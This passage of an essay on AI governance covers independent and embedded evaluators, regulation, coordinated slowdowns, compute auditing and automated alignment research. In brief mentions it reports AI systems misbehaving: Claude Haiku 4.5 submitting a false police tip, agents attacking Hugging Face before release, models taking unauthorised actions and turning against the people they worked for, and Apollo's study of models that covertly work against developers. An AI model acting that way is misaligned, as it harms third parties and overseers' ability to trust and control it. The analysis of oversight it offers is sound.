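This advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old copies, monitor their use, or make anyone switch. Most owners of vulnerable software want the patch, whereas someone who uses an old model because it helps with hacking has a reason to keep it. Any safeguard that the developer wants in every copy therefore has to be ready before release.

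## Independent testing and formal approval

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so anyone with the power to block its release has to do so beforehand. Even a hosted model gets harder to withdraw as more customers depend on it. It therefore matters, for both kinds of model, who can block a release and how long they take to decide.

### Who can say no

| Who | What they can do | What they usually lack |
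|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Delay or cancel a release | Independence, because they gain from releasing |
| Board | Overrule or replace the executives | Time and technical expertise |
| Outside evaluators | Publish a critical finding | Legal power, and any access the company doesn't offer |
| Regulators | Fine a company or restrict a model, where a law allows it | Expert staff, and often the law itself |
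| Courts | Order a company to stop or to pay | Speed, because somebody usually has to sue first |

To refuse approval for good reasons, reviewers need access to the model and the company's records, the expertise to understand them, enough time, independence from anyone who wants the model approved, and the power to enforce a refusal. AI can supply much of the expertise and do a month's reading in an afternoon. A regulator with a thousand AIs working as capable researchers would no longer have to rely on a company's explanation of its own tests, but it would still need legal authority to see the tests and act on them.

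Using AI labour can make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free tokens (units of model use), most of which METR used for data analysis. An evaluator who uses a company's model to judge that company has to consider whether the model handles evidence about its maker fairly. A rival's model would avoid this problem, but few companies would want a rival's model to process their secrets.

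Access also creates a security problem. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Still, companies have a reason to be careful about what they share with a small nonprofit, which has to spend money on security before it can get much access.

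### Nine weeks on one argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* records in unusual detail how outsiders checked that argument.

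The review officially began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement. The supplement contained the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its final text on 27 April. METR published the review on 8 May, 63 days after the official start.

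The private material mattered because some of the survey's worst problems were in its wording. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. Employees were also told in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

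Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enough to be dangerous.

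METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research.

Better AI could have shortened much of this. The list of disagreements took up to 19 days to write, and a capable agent might have drafted it in an hour. Anthropic could have rerun the survey with better answer options in about a week. But nobody could have had the evidence from months of public use on the day of release, however quickly they worked.

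The delay also made the verdict less useful, because it covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic had already described the more capable Mythos Preview in April. Even a correct verdict can therefore arrive when people mainly need one on a newer model.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of this pilot, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR prepared a second version of the review to reflect the corrections it expected, including one for the employee who had not answered. METR had no power to stop a release, but it found a mistake and apparently persuaded Anthropic to fix it.

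### Testers inside the company

Outside testing used to happen mostly in the last weeks before a release. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final candidates. METR, one of those testers, had less time with o3 than with the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also said that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

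More time to test the finished model would not have solved the main problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so long before any release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them. Companies use new models internally first, and the risk then depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by prompting the model.

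In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
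|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
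| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes about it, which is an improvement on the spring pilot. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic also decides what belongs in those categories.

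OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its assessors get the access their agreed task requires, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo considers internal use one of the main reasons to have embedded evaluators.

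Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. One limit, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

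Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may be the most useful of the terms, because the committee can press the company's executives in a way that readers of a redacted report can't.

The testing teams are small compared with companies that employ thousands of people. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Apollo's pilot should take about two years of one person's work. AI could help teams of this size do much more, since much of the job is reading logs, rerunning tests and looking for patterns.

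Bot Mutiny reports problems during METR's assessment that more labour would not have solved. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

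Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it is too close to the people it assesses, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority.

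Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator can have influence without it. Brinsa reports that METR, after reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, suggested that "roughly 2" would have been a more informative description of the speed-up than "less than 2". The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions.

Readers still have to trust METR on much of the rest. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that could help other developers speed up. In late November, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied within a week in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information,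 and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee could not have obtained the missing evidence by doing more analysis of its own.

### What public officials can do

Evaluators' access depends on agreements that a company can decline to renew. A law doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, but the laws now in force mostly let officials ask questions and punish failures, and they don't require companies to wait for permission.

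The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

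California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline from 1 January 2027. Neither state requires approval before release.

Three proposals in the US Congress would each go further, creating a regulator within the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

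The three proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

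Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time, and the regulator would be preparing to oversee models far more capable than those the Act was written for.

Some of those 18 months would go on work that AI can speed up, such as drafting rules and building tests. A new regulator also has to hire people, get them security clearances and consult those affected by the rules. Congress could shorten the wait by letting the regulator use its simplest powers first, such as demanding documents, which takes much less preparation than judging whether a model is safe.

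Experienced regulators haven't solved the problem either. US banking regulators have detailed guidance on checking the models that banks use, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. AI could help regulators write better guidance, but the guidance would still need to last long enough for banks to follow it.

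### A false tip to the police

Reporting deadlines help only after somebody has noticed a problem. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did no harm because it was marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

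Although the delay lasted two months, a person or a monitoring model reading the log would probably have understood within minutes that something had gone wrong. Cheap AI labour could remove almost all of this kind of delay if the company ran the monitor on every session and told it what to look for.

Somebody would still have had to decide whom to tell. Companies can settle much of this beforehand by naming a person on duty, listing contacts and setting a threshold for calling them. Without such a plan, a monitor's warning may wait in a queue with thousands of others.

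California's law would probably not have helped here. Its 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has no deadline. A false tip that harmed nobody would also probably not meet the state's definition of a critical safety incident. Regulators could partly fix this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and report how long they took to notice each problem.

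### Whether the delay is worth it

METR's review was useful even though it took nine weeks to agree with Anthropic's conclusion and the model stayed on the market throughout. METR found Anthropic's reasons too weak and agreed for different ones. If the next model had been dangerous, Anthropic's survey might well have missed it.

A simple calculation helps to separate the two views. Suppose a review delays a release by W weeks, each week of delay costs c, and the review has a probability q of preventing a harm of size H. The delay is worth it if

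qH > cW

A nine-week review with a 1% chance of preventing a harm is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than 900 times as bad as a week of delay. If the review took one week and had the same chance of preventing the harm, the threshold would fall to 100 times. People who want faster reviews are right that shortening them makes many more reviews worthwhile.

However, q may not stay at 1%. Reviewers who save time by accepting the company's account will prevent less harm, and the drop in q may outweigh the reduction in W. q also depends on whether evaluators have the power to make the company act on their findings. If a company ignores half of its evaluators' serious warnings, q halves, and the harm at stake has to be twice as large to justify the same delay.

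The effect of a delay also depends on what is awaiting approval. Delaying a new model means the company loses sales and users go without the model's benefits, while delaying a new safeguard leaves users exposed to the harm it would prevent. A procedure that is sensible for models could easily do more damage than good when applied to safeguards.

This calculation leaves out who makes the decision. Even if a company analysed its model quickly and correctly, it would still be judging its own product on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk. An official who approves a model has to explain the decision in public and may lose their job over it. Companies can't produce that accountability with better analysis, because its value comes from the official's position.

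A hearing next week can be as fair as one next year if both sides have had time to prepare, and AI can shorten the preparation. People outside the process are harder to hurry, because they have to find out about a proposal, work out how it affects them and respond, often without expert help. A two-day consultation would be long enough for the company's agents but would exclude almost everyone else.

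Much of the delay in these cases came from arranging access, fixing avoidable mistakes and noticing problems late. Little of that time was spent giving the public a say. This suggests procedures could be much faster without losing much legitimacy, as long as someone independent still makes the decision and has the evidence to make it well.

### Work that can start early

A bad survey question is easiest to fix before anyone has answered it. If METR had seen Anthropic's questions in advance, it could have asked for a "very unlikely" option in an afternoon. Companies and evaluators could likewise agree on tests, passing scores and categories of secret information before a model exists. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Evaluators could begin as soon as the developer writes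 those claims down, and prepare most of their tests while the model is still training.

Evaluators can also establish their credentials early. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Hadfield and Clark for governments to license private regulators, which would check whether AI companies comply with the rules. AEF-1, an existing voluntary standard, gives evaluators a checklist for independence, access and transparency, and Transluce plans to use it at OpenAI. The standard doesn't require access to the development process, the code or the people who build the systems. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

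Some reviews don't have to wait for a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment covered the month up to 16 March, regardless of what the companies were releasing. METR published it in May, about two months later, so a regular review can still be out of date when it appears. Staff who already work inside a company could shorten that gap, because they don't have to negotiate access and learn the company's systems each time.

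Examiners who work closely with the people they assess for years may come to see things their way, or hope for a job with them. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols. Evaluators could also rotate their staff, but each new person would need time to learn the systems, which would offset some of the time saved by a long working relationship.

Even a well-prepared evaluator has to examine the final model, because late training can change its behaviour. Someone then has to take responsibility for deciding whether to approve it. Regulators could reserve formal approval for the changes that need it most. For example, they could let companies tighten a filter or add a monitor at once and report it afterwards, but require approval before anyone loosens or removes either safeguard.

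## Agreement between companies and between governments

A company's leaders can settle a dispute between two of its teams, but nobody has that authority over rival AI companies, or over the United States and China. These companies and governments have to agree, and any of them can refuse.

### Setting priorities inside one company

Even inside a company, priorities get harder to settle as AI supplies more ideas. By June 2026, Anthropic's staff were already producing more ideas than the company could pursue. Suppose a safety team used to have ten good proposals a year and enough computing power for five. If agents raise the number of proposals to 100 and the team can now run ten, it has to turn down 90 instead of five. Agents can help rank the proposals, but they can't settle how much computing power the safety team should get, because any increase takes computing power from teams that train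 models or serve customers.

A company's managers can decide to pause training in an afternoon if they have to. When OpenAI's managers paused some of its training in the summer, every affected team had to comply, but OpenAI's rivals were free to keep training.

### Two developers who would both rather slow down

Suppose developers A and B are about equally advanced, and each can either slow down for a year or continue at full speed. The numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, counting profit, market position and the risk of disaster. A's value comes first.

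| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Developers A and B each get 8 if both slow down and 4 if both continue, so they prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But if B slows down, A gets 10 by continuing and only 8 by slowing down too. If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 2 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. The same is true for B, so they race. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

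*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a paper by Amanda Askell and others that describes AI safety as a problem of this type. Felstead's example is the 2023 open letter that called on all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

Companies can coordinate quickly when nobody loses by going first. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed weaknesses in current cryptography and both brought forward their upgrades, but each had good reason to upgrade regardless of what the other did.

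A thousand AI researchers checking the table could change what A and B do only if they showed that a number was wrong. Suppose they found that racing ahead alone was more dangerous than the developers had thought, and so worth 7 instead of 10. Each developer would then prefer to slow down if the other did, but would still continue if the other continued. The developers would no longer need to punish cheating, but each would need to be confident that the other would slow down.

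In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A month later, employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories soon reached 1,171.

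One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that the companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This could be enough to get developers talking if each would slow down once the others did. If each would still gain by cheating, they also need a way to detect it.

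### What detection changes

Suppose A and B agree to slow down for 12 months, and the numbers in the table are what each gets per month. If A cheats from the start and B finds out after m months, B goes back to full speed. A then gets 10 a month before discovery and 4 a month afterwards:

10m + 4(12 − m) = 48 + 6m

Keeping the agreement is worth 8 × 12 = 96, so cheating is worth more only if B takes more than eight months to notice. Fines or restrictions on buying chips would make cheating even less attractive.

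This calculation may be too hopeful. Anthropic points out that a developer who continues while others pause could take the lead. If a few months of secret research gave A a lasting advantage, B couldn't undo it by returning to full speed. An agreement with a fixed end date also gets weaker as that date approaches. If B needs a month to notice cheating, A can cheat in the last month and B will find out too late to respond. Knowing this, B may decide to cheat first. The developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on penalties that outlast the slowdown, or by ending the slowdown when they have specific safety evidence instead of on a set date.

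### What a slowdown would limit

According to Anthropic, the parties to a credible pause have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They also have to decide which activities it covers and how to check them.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed an early scheme for AI developers to pause work together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, ranging from voluntary pauses to legally required ones.

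More recent proposals often limit the research itself, so that the limits can apply before a test result shows danger. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four options for the US government.

| Option | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That nobody is improving models |
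| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | How the company divides its computing power |
| Limit on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models do the research |
| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Whether outside assessors' risk estimates are sound |

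Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option if officials can make it work, because it targets the risk directly. It also depends most on judgement, since assessors would have to estimate the risk from the same indirect evidence that makes safety claims hard to validate. Even a limit of 1% a month would allow a total risk of about 11% over a year.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It starts with embedded evaluators at every leading company, followed by common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it can take alone. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei also proposed capability checkpoints as triggers.

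By November, Amodei was calling for legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, although Anthropic had said in June that it would probably join a verified temporary pause. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. Until people settle that, two companies can both support pacing and disagree about whether either is doing it.

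An agreement's scope matters as much as its trigger. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra mostly moved work to its other models, and an agreement covering only the most advanced model at each company could have the same effect. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds caps on computing power for research about as good as a delay before companies can use new models for research, or slightly better. Caps slow research immediately, while delays have more long-term benefits, so the post favours combining them if that is politically possible.

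### Checking a rival's computers

Almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on knowing what they are being used for. Without that knowledge, a company could do forbidden research on computers that nobody monitors (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could report their use of computing power. Each company would log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and, for research, the code and data. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research.

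The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the company had mislabelled 10% of the computing power in this category, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled only 1%, the chance would be 26% for one sample, but 26 samples over a year would almost certainly include at least one. These odds of detection assume that the auditor recognises mislabelled work and that the log is complete.

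A dishonest company could undermine both assumptions by using computers outside the audited system or describing capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method couldn't withstand this, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, which is an estimate rather than a test result. If they mean 6% of all the company's computing power, a company allowed to use 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but about a third of the 64% in the example.

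The parties would also need someone to decide disputed cases. Dean and Larsen count any research that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also makes models safer, so the cap could cover much of a safety team's work. Within one country, a regulator or court could rule on these cases. The United States and China would have to create a body to do this, and either could ignore its rulings.

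The time gained might be modest. In a post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI-driven progress, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough. By Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, cutting research computing from 64% to 15% of a company's total, with labour unchanged, would leave research on algorithms at about 52% of its former pace. The slowdown could be larger because AI agents, which supply much of the labour, need computing power too. But because the cap is a share, it allows more research as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power doubled every year, it would regain its original amount of research computing in about two years.

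### A legal obstacle

US companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law. Felstead explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for it. Even a court that considered the reasons might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

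The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together could draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators. AI could write the legal arguments in a day, but the companies would still have to wait for a court to rule on them or for officials to issue guidance. Congress could largely remove the problem by requiring a slowdown, because companies would then be slowing down to comply with the law rather than by agreement with each other.

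### Fear of losing the lead

Many opponents of a slowdown worry that China would catch up. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that Anthropic's June essay never mentions China, whose participation a global pause would require. Anthropic did acknowledge that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

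Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. If so, the United States could slow its research and keep most of its advantage, as long as export controls on chips hold. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't. If five US companies split the US total equally and China put all of its computing power into one project, each company would have about 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project.

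Lifland and colleagues add that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A slowdown by the United States alone would therefore be less of a disadvantage than the two-developer table suggests, but this effect is small if Chinese researchers are making most of their progress independently.

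Parties to an agreement could also hide their research. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs have many other uses. Goldstein thinks a pause couldn't be enforced without control of the chip supply chain. It may also be the best place to start, because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates chip manufacturing. But monitoring new chips wouldn't reveal how people use the ones they already have.

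### Companies that ask for rules

Another objection is that a leading company may call for a slowdown out of self-interest, because it can gain from rules that hold everyone back. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A cap on the share of computing power used for research, for example, would still leave the company with the most chips doing the most research.

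Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports many of Amodei's proposals but objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying ahead to raise safety standards. He argues that this strategy encourages others to race too, which is not worth it if those standards are still too low. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

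We can't judge from the companies' motives whether a slowdown is a good idea, since the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, who are trying to catch up with Anthropic, also responded favourably to one. But those motives are a good reason not to let the companies write the thresholds or judge their own compliance. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

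### Finding terms and getting consent

AI could do much of the work of finding terms for an agreement. Agents could draft it in English and Chinese, check that the two versions match, and compare thousands of combinations of caps, penalties and end dates. The hard part is knowing what each side would accept, because both have a reason to hide it. Each side would probably also want its own AI, since neither could be sure the other's was impartial.

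Working out terms already takes much less time than getting people to accept them. Lifland and colleagues worked out their four options in "the better part of a week" and thought the US government could start requiring a slowdown with little preparation. Three years earlier, *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed triggers for pausing and conditions for resuming. Yet by early December 2026, no federal law limited the pace of AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, but they may still disagree about any particular limit.

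AI could help more with monitoring. Auditors could use models to sort computing jobs, much as Anthropic had Claude search its transcripts. But Anthropic was searching its own records for incidents it wanted to find. A company with something to hide could leave jobs out of the log or write descriptions that mislead the model.

Anthropic says earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build because they needed infrastructure and trust. AI could design monitoring equipment quickly, but people would still have to install it and let inspectors in. Frequent reports might build trust faster than yearly inspections, since a company that reports every two weeks has 26 chances a year to show its figures are accurate. But a company that planned to cheat only once, at the most valuable moment, could send accurate reports until then.

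The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. Their presidents ended a summit in September without a formal AI agreement, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the talks would begin by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet.

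Engineers could set up the incident channel in days, but neither government will know whether the other uses it honestly until an incident occurs that one of them would rather hide.

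## What this means for plans that rely on automated alignment research

Without an agreement to slow down, AI companies have to make their models safe as fast as the models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to keep up by having AI do much of the alignment research. Versions of this plan differ in what AI would have to do and how much time would remain for everything else.

### Three versions of the plan

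In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI that could do alignment research about as well as the best human researchers and was safe enough to use for that work. It could work faster and try many more ideas in parallel, so it wouldn't have to be smarter than them. People would use it to help align more capable systems instead of solving the whole problem themselves. Leike thought the main bottleneck was talent, since the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that judging alignment research is easier than producing it.

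OpenAI set up a team around automated alignment research in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's goal as aligning superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy, human-level AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI later abandoned that strategy, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company still considers automated alignment research urgent. Leike moved to Anthropic and still supports the original plan. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

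Bowkis and colleagues criticise the stepwise plan, in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. People hand over a little more of the research each time, and agents take over the main responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant task. Leike supports a plan of this kind and expects the change to be gradual enough for safeguards to improve along with the models.

In the most demanding version of these plans, most alignment work happens in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, attributes this view to some researchers and forecasters. Leike gives no such figure but warns that there might not be much time. According to the position paper, the view rests on the claim that AI capability is what limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as the risks grow.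 The paper calls this claim a critical error and argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

Leike's premise about talent has held up for some tasks. Agents made fast progress on the ten alignment failures because a lack of cheap labour had been holding those problems back. But their work stopped well before outside testing, approval and use, where institutions matter most. Whether institutional capacity is the main limit depends largely on how many times researchers have to go through all those steps.

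### Four rounds in six months

Six months looks like plenty of time if we count labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. At that level, six months would provide about 15,000 agent-years, although only some would go to safety.

The critical period looks much shorter if we count it in rounds. In one round, researchers develop a fix, other people test and approve it, and everyone learns what to try next. The 100-day project from earlier, with 60 days of research and 40 of review, testing and approval, is one round. The table shows how many rounds would fit into the critical period, one after another.

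| Case | Days per round | Rounds in 180 days | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Research ten times as fast | 46 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| The same, with a longer review queue | 76 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Research takes no time | 40 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Research ten times as fast, with no checks | 6 | 30 | 61 |

About four rounds fit into six months when research is ten times as fast, compared with just under two at the original speed. OpenAI's 2023 team gave itself four years, enough for more than 14 rounds at the original speed. A tenfold speed-up therefore doesn't come close to making up for having six months instead of four years.

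Anthropic's releases in 2025 suggest that the old pace in the table is roughly realistic. According to Leike, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released 130 days earlier, and Opus 4.5 improved on it 56 days later. That makes two rounds in 186 days, although teams probably worked on both models at once and Anthropic didn't wait for outside approval of the kind in the example.

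Nobody knows how many rounds alignment needs. Leike reports that, in Anthropic's tests, a few simple changes to the training data and rewards almost stopped agents from turning against the people they worked for. If the remaining problems are as easy to fix, four rounds may be enough. But Leike also describes today's work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce, and in July 2026 AISI recorded unauthorised actions by later models. Further training may also undo some fixes. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the next model would certainly go through, and finding out could use up a round.

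The stepwise plan also needs each step to be small. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 30% during a 46-day round, so a test that worked on one model has a fair chance of working on the next. If progress speeds up and the rounds don't get shorter, each assessment has to cover a larger increase.

### What parallel projects add

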